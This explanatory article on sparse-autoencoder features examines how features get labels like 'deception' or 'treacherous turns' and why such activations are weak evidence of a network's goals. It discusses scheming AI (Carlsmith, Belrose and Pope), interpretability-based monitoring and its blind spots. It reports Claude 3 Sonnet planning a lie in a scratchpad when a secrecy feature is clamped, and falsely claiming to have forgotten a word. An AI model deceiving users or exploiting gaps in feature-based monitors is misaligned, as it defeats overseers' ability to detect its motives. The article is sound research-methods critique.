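# Mislabeled sparse-autoencoder features and false attributions of goals to neural networks

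## What a dictionary feature is, and what it takes to call one a goal

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands or millions, and people or other language models then give the features short names. Some names are harmless, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", but others sound like motives, such as "deception", "power-seeking" and "strategic manipulation". Because an SAE analyzes a model's internal activity rather than just its output, safety researchers hope to use it to learn whether a model is hiding something.

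When a feature labeled "deception" activates while a model writes an answer, concluding that the model intends to deceive requires two separate pieces of evidence. The first is evidence that the label fits the feature, and the second is evidence that the network has a motive to deceive, rather than only representing the concept of deception. The feature's activation alone provides neither.

### From activations to features

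A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running total called the residual stream. Each layer takes the total so far as input, computes something from it and adds the result. Halfway through the model, the stream therefore holds, summed into one vector, much of what the earlier layers have computed about the token and its context.

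Single numbers in that vector seldom mean much by themselves. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the network stores more concepts than the vector has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. The directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who applied SAEs to the AI company Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, find the hypothesis persuasive and useful but admit that it has had little testing.

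An SAE tries to undo the superposition. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation vector. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a value for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value:

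$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Including the length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ prevents training from reducing the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the directions long.) The reconstruction error is $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest feature values for each input, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe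 as a common choice in recent work.

A toy case with two dimensions and three features shows the trade that the loss enforces. Let the decoder directions be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$, each of length 1. Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so this is superposition in miniature. Let the encoder use the same directions with a bias of $-0.2$ each, leave the decoder bias at zero, and set $\lambda = 0.4$. For the activation $\mathbf{x} = (3, 1)$ the features come out as

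$$f_1 = 3 - 0.2 = 2.8, \qquad f_2 = 1 - 0.2 = 0.8, \qquad f_3 = \text{ReLU}(-1.8 - 0.8 - 0.2) = 0$$

The rebuilt vector is $(2.8, 0.8)$. Its squared error is $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$ and the penalty is $0.4 \times 3.6 = 1.44$, so the loss is 1.52. A perfect copy, with values 3 and 1, would have no error but a loss of 1.60, so training leads to values that are slightly too low. Switching feature 2 off would raise the loss to 2.16, so it stays on.

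Someone could name the three features "deception", "business email" and "cookery", then shuffle the names, and every number in the calculation would stay the same. The loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which Templeton and colleagues call a proxy for what they want, features that a person can understand.

### How a feature gets its name, and how steering tests it

Peng and colleagues distinguish between features and concepts, which are easily confused. A feature is a number that the SAE computes, while a concept is a quality, described in ordinary language, that a text has or lacks. A label is therefore a guess that a feature tracks a particular concept.

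To guess what a feature represents, a researcher usually starts by reading its top-activating examples, the passages in a large body of text that activate it most strongly. Nobody can do this for millions of features, so a language model often writes the label. The researcher gives it some passages with high values and some with low ones, and asks it to name what the high ones have in common. To score the label, the researcher has a language model mark whether further passages contain the concept, then measures how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values.

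A feature can fire where the labeled concept is absent or fail to fire where it is present, and these errors should be counted separately. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages involve deception, and a feature labeled "deception" fires on 50 passages, 45 of them deceptive. Its specificity, the share of firings where the concept is present (which statisticians would call precision), is 90%. Its sensitivity, the share of deceptive passages on which it fires, is 45%. Anyone who reads only the passages on which the feature fires will think the label is excellent, because they won't see the 55 deceptive passages it missed.

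Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features with straightforward meanings, and found high specificity wherever the features fired strongly. Specificity was lower at weaker activations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, partly because many features may represent something narrower than the examples show. An inactive "deception" feature is therefore poor evidence of honesty until someone has measured how often it fails to fire when deception is present.

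Reading examples does not establish that the feature affects anything. For that, researchers steer. They overwrite a feature's value with one of their own choosing, $c$, and let the later layers carry on from the altered activation:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

In the toy case, clamping feature 1 at 10 moves the activation from $(3, 1)$ to $(10.2, 1)$. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction is related to the bridge, but no evidence that Sonnet already thought it was the bridge before the clamping. The result of the same experiment is much easier to overread when the feature has a sinister name. If a model lies when such a feature is clamped at ten times its normal maximum, we learn that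 the direction can produce lying text, but not what the feature does at its ordinary strength.

Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations of SAEs from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification tasks to compare classifiers built on SAE features with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property straight from the model's activations. The SAE classifiers did not outperform the probes. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four other methods beat the SAE at detection, and that prompting and fine-tuning both beat it at steering. Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to information lost in reconstruction. They argue that SAEs are useful when the researcher does not know in advance which concept to look for, though they acknowledge that newer results with known concepts look better.

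That reconciles the findings fairly well, but it is a problem for researchers using SAEs to look for deception. They can specify that concept beforehand, so a probe is the natural alternative. SAEs have the advantage in finding concepts nobody specified, but someone then has to guess what to call them.

### Four readings of "deception"

Suppose a car dealer uses a language model to answer buyers' questions. Its instructions state that one car has a failing gearbox. When a buyer asks about that car's faults, the model writes that there are none on record, and a feature labeled "deception" fires on that sentence. This could have several explanations.

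The feature may fire on text about deception. Stories of fraud are often set in used-car sales, so the feature might be responding only to that setting. This can be tested with an honest answer to the same buyer: if the feature fires there too, it has picked up the setting. Supporting a label at this level requires showing specificity and sensitivity on passages that were not used to choose the label. These should include passages full of the vocabulary of lying in which nobody lies, and passages in which someone lies in bland words.

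The feature may instead fire when the model judges someone else to be deceptive, such as a buyer who claims that a rival dealer offered him the same car at half the price. Testing this requires pairs of nearly identical texts, one where the speaker knows the statement is false and one where he sincerely believes it. Cases where the model judges wrongly are even more useful, because a feature that tracks the model's judgement should reflect its mistakes too, for example by firing on an honest buyer whom the model treats as a liar in its answers.

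A third possibility is that the feature fires when the model itself deceives, which is how most people would read the label. Showing this requires independent evidence that the model has the true answer available while it writes the false one. The dealer's instructions are part of that evidence, since they mention the gearbox. But a model can lose track of a detail in a long prompt, and then the false sentence is an error, not a lie. One could ask the same model about the car in a setting that gives it no reason to conceal anything. One also needs to compare the feature's activity on honest mistakes and on fiction that a user requested. If it fires just as strongly on these, it may track false statements or storytelling rather than deception.

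Finally, the feature may help cause the deception. Only an intervention can show this, preferably one on the behaviour as it occurs naturally. Researchers can lower the feature in runs where the model would otherwise hide the gearbox fault, then check whether the answer mentions the fault while staying fluent and on topic. Lowering some unrelated features by a similar amount tests whether any disturbance has the same effect. Even a clean result leaves other explanations possible. For example, the feature might carry the information "this is a sales pitch". If the concealment depends on that information, lowering the feature would lead the model to disclose the fault, even though the feature has nothing in particular to do with lying.

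More than one of these readings can be true of a feature, but a stronger reading does not imply the weaker ones. A feature could contribute to one kind of lie and be inactive during all the others. Templeton and colleagues make a related distinction between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They also give an example of an alarming activation that might have a mundane cause. A feature for dangerous AI could be active because the model is explaining to a user that its training made it harmless.

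### What a goal adds

Suppose the dealer's model passes all of these tests, so that it deceived the buyer and the feature both tracked the deception and helped cause it. Deception still need not be one of the model's goals. The model may have deceived the buyer about the gearbox because it was imitating sales copy, following an instruction to sound positive, or trying to make the sale. Only in the last case is the model pursuing an outcome, and that outcome is the sale, with deception as a means to it.

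To attribute a goal to a network is to claim that it has an internal objective that guides its behaviour, not just a representation of the concept. Such a network represents some outcome and adapts its actions to the circumstances in ways that keep bringing that outcome about. Carlsmith (2023) uses a similar standard in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether advanced AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He counts a system as goal-directed if it is well understood as using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He contrasts this with "sphex-ish" systems (named after a digger wasp with rigid routines), which no longer seem to pursue a goal when their inputs change slightly.

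So to test for a goal, we have to vary the situation. For example, a buyer could tell the car dealer's model that he will only buy from someone who admits to faults. If the model's goal is to make the sale, it should now disclose the gearbox problem, but if it only has a habit of writing cheerful copy, it should carry on as before. We can't distinguish these possibilities from an activation recorded on one sentence in one conversation, however well somebody has checked the label.

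*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a formal version of this test, due to MacDermott and colleagues. It counts a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "this decision optimises that function" predicts the decision well. In the stock example, a mouse in a grid with a piece of cheese scores lowest if it moves at random and highest if it always takes the uniquely best step. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that without the cheese, all paths are equally good, so the test can't distinguish a searching mouse from a wandering one. Even with the cheese, it is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

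Rajcic and Søgaard see the same problem in attempts to find goals inside a network. Xu and Rivera, for example, trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether its training had used sparse or dense loss functions, and took sparsity to correspond to goal-directedness. It is unclear why a probe for one goal should not count as a probe for a slightly finer or coarser goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any such attempt measures how well a formal model fits the system.

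This conclusion is probably too strong for the examples they give. The mouse's behaviour in one grid is consistent with many goals, but further grids would narrow them down. Researchers could move the cheese, swap it for another kind or feed the mouse first. But their point about granularity matters for labels. The goal behind a feature named "deception" might be to close a sale, please the dealer or steer away from an awkward topic, and giving the feature a one-word name means choosing a level of description that nobody has tested.

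### Do networks have goals inside them?

Some researchers doubt that anything in a trained network corresponds to the goal attributed to it. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) contrast goal realism with goal reductionism and side with the latter. Goal realism holds that goals are explanatorily basic. In its crudest form, the AI has a "goal slot" and a separate goal-achieving engine that works towards whatever the slot contains. Goal reductionism holds that the network has learned many heuristics that different contexts trigger, and that talk of a goal is a compact way for observers to describe the resulting behaviour.

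One of their reasons is that an engine able to serve any goal needs a lot of machinery that is useless for the goal at hand, and networks trained end to end on a task generally do better than assemblies of reusable parts. Another reason bears more directly on feature labels, because it applies even if the system has an explicit inner objective, as the realist supposes. A hospital planning system might ask a language model for $N$ operation plans, use a classifier to estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the plan with the lowest score. What the system does depends as much on the plans the language model tends to propose as on the classifier. If $N$ is enormous, Belrose and Pope expect plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. They see no reason to expect ingenious schemes against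 litigation. If they are right, a researcher could find the classifier, correctly label it "lawsuit risk", and still predict the system's behaviour badly by calling lawsuit avoidance its goal.

Carlsmith, whose report they are attacking, distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, in which a goal is separate from a general engine for pursuing it, from a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of impulses, habits and local heuristics. He thinks messiness is quite likely in AIs and suspects that humans fall somewhere in between, so he isn't a plain realist about goals. He assumes goal-directedness to ask whether goal-directed models would scheme, and he lists confusion about the notion among his top candidates for where thinking about AI alignment may have gone wrong. Unlike the reductionists, he takes seriously the hypothesis that a model reasons explicitly, and over the long term, about how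 to achieve its goals.

When *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, readers raised objections in the comments. One pointed out that at least some humans do seem to have internal goals, and do scheme, whatever one thinks of reductionism as a philosophy. This is a serious problem for reductionism about minds in general, but it is little evidence about any particular network. Another reader disputed the charge that goal realism leads only to "unfalsifiable speculation", replying that it would be unfalsifiable only if interpretability tools never became good enough to establish whether an AI has such motives. Belrose has described the attack on realism as a fallback. The essay's main target was the argument that training will probably produce schemers because so many different goals would lead a model to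 scheme, and Belrose thinks that argument fails with or without goal realism.

The reply about interpretability is where feature labels come in. Carlsmith wants evidence about a model's motives that does not come from its behaviour, because a schemer would behave well on any test it recognised. An SAE feature looks like just this sort of evidence, and so it can carry a weight in the dispute that no transcript could. Yet Carlsmith also observes that schemers and non-schemers alike will need detailed representations of concepts such as honesty, human values and reward. Bayes' rule makes the consequence plain:

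$$\frac{P(\text{schemer} \mid E)}{P(\text{non-schemer} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{schemer})}{P(E \mid \text{non-schemer})}$$

Let $E$ be the discovery of a "deception" feature. If honest models contain one as often as scheming models do, the last fraction is 1 and the discovery should not change anyone's estimate. Suppose, though, that people take the label for a motive and put the fraction at 5. Carlsmith's rough probability of scheming, for a capable and coherently goal-directed model from standard training, is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and would rise to 62.5%. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and a 0.1% estimate would rise to about 0.5%. (The two estimates are of slightly different things, and serve here only to illustrate the arithmetic.) People can also make the opposite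 mistake, because a feature with low sensitivity fails to activate on much real deception. Anyone who takes its inactivity as a sign of honesty will lower the odds with as little justification.

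## Claude 3 Sonnet's deception and power-seeking features, named from their strongest examples

Many of these goal-like labels date from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries on the same layer of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest one never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working features. That was too many for anyone to read, so the researchers searched for features connected with ways a model could do harm. They found some for deception, secrecy, manipulation and the desire to seize power.

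### How the features got their names

To find features for a concept, the researchers usually started by running a text about it through the model and looking at which features fired most strongly on particular tokens. Strong features often tracked punctuation or syntax, so the researchers also used sets of prompts, keeping features that fired on every prompt about the concept and on none of the contrasting ones. Sometimes a Claude model wrote the prompts, for instance when they wanted examples of "AIs pretending to be good". They used machine-written labels to skim the candidates. For each feature they presented, they printed a few of the 20 passages that activated it most strongly in a large collection of public text.

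Five features appear under the heading of deception, power-seeking and manipulation:

| Label | What the printed passages are about |
|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | AI systems that can program or improve themselves |
| Influence / manipulation | Staying on a boss's radar; reaching a man's heart through his stomach; getting back on a bureau chief's good side |
| Treacherous turns | A company buyer's bait-and-switch; platforms that bring in ads once they dominate; a prosecutor who can break his word after a confession |
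| Biding time / hiding strength | A man who held his peace for nearly ten years; an army that isn't strong enough yet; waiting for the moment for revenge |
| Secrecy or discreetness | Black-ops teams; giving to a synagogue under a pseudonym; secret laws and court orders |

Only the first of these is about AI. "Treacherous turn" is an AI safety term for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong, but the passages printed for that feature are about businesses, lawyers and someone who might run off. In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues describe the same feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". Both names fit the passages, but someone who sees the feature fire while an AI is writing will draw a much more alarming conclusion from "Treacherous turn".

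The appendix also groups a longer list of features, with descriptions mostly written by Claude, under headings that sometimes fit badly. "Power-seeking behavior" includes a feature for political revolution and another for drug-related harm and credit card theft. "Deception and social manipulation" includes "Text expressing an opinion, argument or stance on a topic" and a feature for expressions of empathy, which the main text lists under sycophancy. The number of "deception features" counted from this list therefore depends on how the appendix groups them.

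### What steering added

Templeton and colleagues had evidence beyond reading the features' strongest examples. When they clamped the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed value, Sonnet used a scratchpad, a space for reasoning before the answer, to plan a lie to the user. They also tried steering with a simpler method, using the difference between the model's activations on one or two contrasting pairs of texts. This method matched the features on two of seven concepts. On the other five, including secrecy, only the feature steered the model usefully. This gives the label some support, although the researchers had picked the seven concepts because feature steering already worked on them.

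These results call for caution because interesting effects typically required clamping a feature to values outside the range it had reached on ordinary text. "Scaling Monosemanticity" suggests that this is because the experiments changed one feature at a time, when related features would normally be active together. At roughly 100 times the maximum, the model tends to repeat one token forever. In another demonstration, clamping a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum made Sonnet alternate between racist screeds and attacks on itself for writing them. The paper notes that this doesn't mean Sonnet would say racist things in normal operation, and the same caveat has to apply to the scratchpad lie.

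One experiment came closer to studying naturally occurring deception. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its context, and Sonnet replied that it had. Just before that answer, a feature labeled "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was active. When the researchers clamped this feature at twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and said it could not really forget anything. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

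The steered answer suggests that Sonnet had the information it needed to tell the truth, which is one of the things that separates a lie from a mistake. It is much less certain that Sonnet was torn about lying. The feature's top passages are about people in a quandary, such as a shopper annoyed by an arbitration clause, and a request to do something impossible might activate it whether or not the model goes on to answer falsely. It would help to know how active the feature is when Sonnet gets the same request and admits that it can't comply, and how many unrelated features would also stop the false answer if clamped as hard.

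### The features that fired when Sonnet was asked about itself

Templeton and colleagues also asked Sonnet questions such as "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?", and listed the features that fired most strongly. To remove features that respond to any question, they discarded those that also fired when a user asked about the weather. They report that the remaining features included ones for AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, for ghosts and souls, and for being trapped or confined. Others were for negation words, for employees in service jobs, and for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it.

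The researchers conclude from this list only that Sonnet's representation of its assistant character draws on common tropes about AI. They warn that a feature for dangerous AI does not imply malicious goals, though the list could easily be misread as describing a trapped and resentful mind. Their control was also weak. A question about the weather differs from "How do you feel?" both in topic and in not being about the model, so the comparison can't separate features for the model itself from features for feelings in general. Asking a human character in a story the same questions would have been a closer match.

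How strongly a feature activates on a prompt is also a poor guide to how much it influences the output. In another test, the researchers gave Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, then switched off each active feature in turn to see how the prediction changed. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for California, an obvious step toward "Sacramento", ranked 97th by activity. So the feature for AI rebellion might have had very little effect on what Sonnet said about its feelings.

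Templeton and colleagues say these features are unsurprising, because the model has read many stories of betrayal, yes-men and killer robots. They don't think the features' existence should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They want to know when the features activate, and they list possible future claims, such as that Claude's self-identity includes "trace amounts of identification with violent" fictional AIs. They also say their method could mislead in two ways. A different dictionary might group ideas about AI or dishonesty differently, and a feature's effects might not match what its activating examples suggest. They had seen no evidence of either problem at the time.

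### What the top 20 passages leave out

A feature's strongest examples are a tiny and unusual sample of the text on which it fires. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate the specificity of examples that included weaker activations, on a scale from 0 (text with no connection to the label) to 3 (text that the label cleanly identifies). But the four labels tested were "Golden Gate Bridge", "brain sciences", "monuments and popular tourist attractions" and "transit infrastructure", and "treacherous turns" might not score as well.

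Even simple labels, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, drew criticism. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Robert Aizi worried that naming features after high-activating examples creates "a false sense of security", since most of the bridge feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge. Burget, in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), looked at the same charts and would trust features only above an activation level of about 0.3 to 0.4, which a small fraction of activations reach. Anthropic's researchers say that very weak activations probably don't mean much and that the strongest ones affect behaviour the most. They also say that rounding the weak ones down to zero makes features more specific and only slightly worsens reconstruction.

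Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 passages in a large corpus, and a careful reader has marked which of them are about lying.

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Passages | About lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 160 | 120 (75%) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3,000 | 300 (10%) |
| 0 to 0.2 | 6,000 | 120 (2%) |
| All | 10,000 | 820 (8.2%) |

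All of the top 20 passages are about lying, so a researcher who reads only those will call this the "lying" feature. She should expect about nine of 20 to be about lying if she instead reads four passages from each band, and only one or two if she draws 20 at random from all the firings.

Suppose a researcher labels a feature "lying" after reading the 20 passages that activate it most strongly, then reads passages that activate it more weakly. If these are about surprise parties, sealed bids, poker hands and medical confidentiality, a better label is "one person knows something that another doesn't", and lying is just the most vivid case. If they have nothing in common, she might keep "lying" as a label for strong activations and treat the weak ones as noise. The top 20 would look the same in both cases, so she can't choose between the labels from those passages alone.

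If the feature fires at 0.3 of its maximum while a model is explaining how a sealed-bid auction works, a monitoring screen that displays only labels will show "lying". But only 10% of the passages in that activation range are about lying, and even those may not contain a lie by the model.

Setting a threshold makes the feature more specific but less sensitive. If the feature counts as active only above 0.6, 160 of its 200 firings (80%) are about lying. If the corpus contains 4,000 passages about lying, the feature catches 820 of them (about 21%) without the threshold and 160 (4%) with it.

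To measure a feature's sensitivity on real text, researchers need passages about the concept that they collected without using the feature and without favoring the examples its label brings to mind. Templeton and colleagues did a basic check of the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Korean, Russian and Greek, and it was the most active feature in every one. That is a good result for a landmark with a fixed name, but there is no article whose first sentence would test a deception feature in the same way.

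"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes a more demanding check of a feature for errors in code. The feature fired on a misspelled variable in Python, which suggested several labels, and tests on other inputs narrowed them down. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector. It then fired on division by zero, which ruled out "typos in code".

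### An earlier warning from BERT

Researchers at Google had encountered the problem with top examples three years earlier, in work that didn't use SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used BERT, an older language model, to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers from the model's final layer. They called each position in the list a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values.

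In questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

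To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took about 625,000 sentences from four corpora (two of them drawn from Wikipedia) and had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a randomly chosen direction, and some were random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it was a top ten or a random draw. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. This suggests the neurons' patterns were real, but a neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

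The results for random directions are more troubling. Both annotators saw a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets of top examples for these directions, as high a rate as for the neurons, although nobody had reason to think that BERT uses the directions for anything. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents that theme.

The explanation is partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, distinct enough that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activations. Changing the corpus therefore changes which cluster lies furthest out. The annotators also introduced some error, since the one who found the most patterns per set found almost three times as many as the one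 who found the fewest.

Some directions in BERT do keep their meaning from one kind of text to another, though one can't tell which from a single corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. In any single corpus this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against about 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, which is a small share but far more than chance would produce.

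SAE features should be less prone than BERT's neurons to labels that fit one corpus but not another. They are inactive on most text, and in Sonnet a random selection of features was more specific than a random selection of neurons. Sonnet's example passages also came from a broad mixture of sources. But Templeton and colleagues point out that neither this mixture nor the dictionaries' training data included conversations in the chat format Sonnet uses with its users. This matters because people most want to know about deception in chat, where a "biding time" label based on films and novels would be applied to a different kind of text.

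### What later researchers changed

Researchers responded in part by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of individual neurons, took its examples from the Pile, a mixture of many datasets, and found that every set of top examples came from at least two of those datasets. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of context.

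Mixing corpora does not address weak activations, so researchers changed which examples they sample. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tested each label on 100 passages where the feature fired, with ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it did not. Labels written from top examples were concise and seldom matched passages where the feature did not fire. But they failed to describe many of the passages where it did, and they got worse faster than labels written from the whole range as the activation weakened. A test on top examples alone would have hidden this. Labels written from the whole range could be too broad. In the invented example, that would be like replacing "lying" with "people and information", which covers nearly every passage where the feature fires but also many where it does not.

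As a compromise, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave its labeler up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. Its tests included random inactive passages and harder ones, where the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction fired. For a "lying" feature, the harder passages might be about secrets or fiction, which a sloppy label gets wrong. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how such choices affect labels' scores, still followed the older practice of giving the labeler the ten highest-activating sentences and testing the labels against random inactive ones.

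*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested sensitivity by having a language model write passages that resembled a feature's activating examples, then checking whether the feature fired on them. The test doesn't use the feature's label, so a bad label can't affect the result. Other methods generate text from the label itself, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that text generated from one published label, for web development instructions, didn't activate the feature at all. Tian and colleagues found that many features with a clear meaning had poor sensitivity, and human readers confirmed that the passages the features missed resembled the originals. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven types of SAE they tried. If that trend extends to dictionaries as large as Sonnet's, a "deception" feature's failure to fire is less reassuring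 in the 34-million-feature dictionary than in the smallest one, even though the larger dictionary has more features with names like that.

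## The coffee feature that fires on coffins: automated descriptions and their scores

Researchers outside Anthropic have no access to Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so they cannot check the labels on its features. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) therefore repeated the main experiments on a public model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model, had written the feature labels.

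### Labels that fit and labels that didn't

Many of the labels fit how the features behaved. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on "coffee" and "espresso" in an English paragraph, and on coffee words in its German and Japanese translations. Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, and the feature's activation rose at each level. When they strengthened the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita". Some labels for more abstract concepts also matched both the features' activations and the effects of strengthening them. When a feature for regret and mourning was strengthened, the model responded to a prompt about the best thing that ever happened to the speaker with a sad story.

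A feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it also fired on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with a coffin, but when they turned the feature down, it wrote about a casket. The feature seems to track the token "coff" in any word. If they had steered it only on prompts about drinks, it would probably have passed as a coffee feature.

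A feature labeled as being about Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", fired strongly on a photographer's exposure settings. Turning that feature down removed the word "exposure" from an answer about cameras.

Labels were also a poor way to tell similar features apart. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee, so Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how all five features responded. The intended feature responded most strongly on only two of the five lists. One of the five, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", did not fire on the word "coffee" by itself but did fire on whatever followed "cup of" or "drank", even "poison". A feature in layer 15, supposedly about climate change, was active on about 97% of tokens.

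Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to show that labels can fail, and say they lacked the resources for a representative survey. We therefore can't infer from their study what share of labels are wrong, or whether the same failures occur in Claude. They argue that a few easily found failures are reason enough for concern in safety-critical uses. That seems right for a monitor that raises an alarm when one feature fires, since its reliability depends on the accuracy of that feature's label, not on the average accuracy of all labels.

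### From passages to a label to a score

The usual method for writing such labels predates SAEs for large models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of a GPT-2 neuron from text on which the neuron was active. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 but noted that they were still worse than those written by humans. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later reported that even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates and little or no success at predicting the neurons' causal effects.

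For SAE features, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a cheaper pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on about 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires.
2. Pick 40 passages on which the feature fires, each 32 tokens long. Mark the tokens that activate it, list the activation values, and ask a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description of what the passages have in common.
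3. Give the description to a scorer, again a language model, and ask it to predict where the feature fires in other passages.

The first two steps cost about $200 per million features. For the third, Paulo and colleagues compare several kinds of score. The original one, simulation, asks for a predicted value $\hat{a}_t$ for every token $t$ and compares it with the true value $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

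If each word in "She drank coffee by the coffin" is one token, the feature's true values might be $(0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 6)$. A scorer given the label "coffee" might predict $(0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0)$, which gives a correlation of 0.76. If the sentence ended in "door" instead and the feature did not fire there, the same label would score 1.

The scores that take less compute use yes-or-no questions instead of predicted values. In detection, the scorer predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are already marked, and the scorer predicts whether the feature fires on them.

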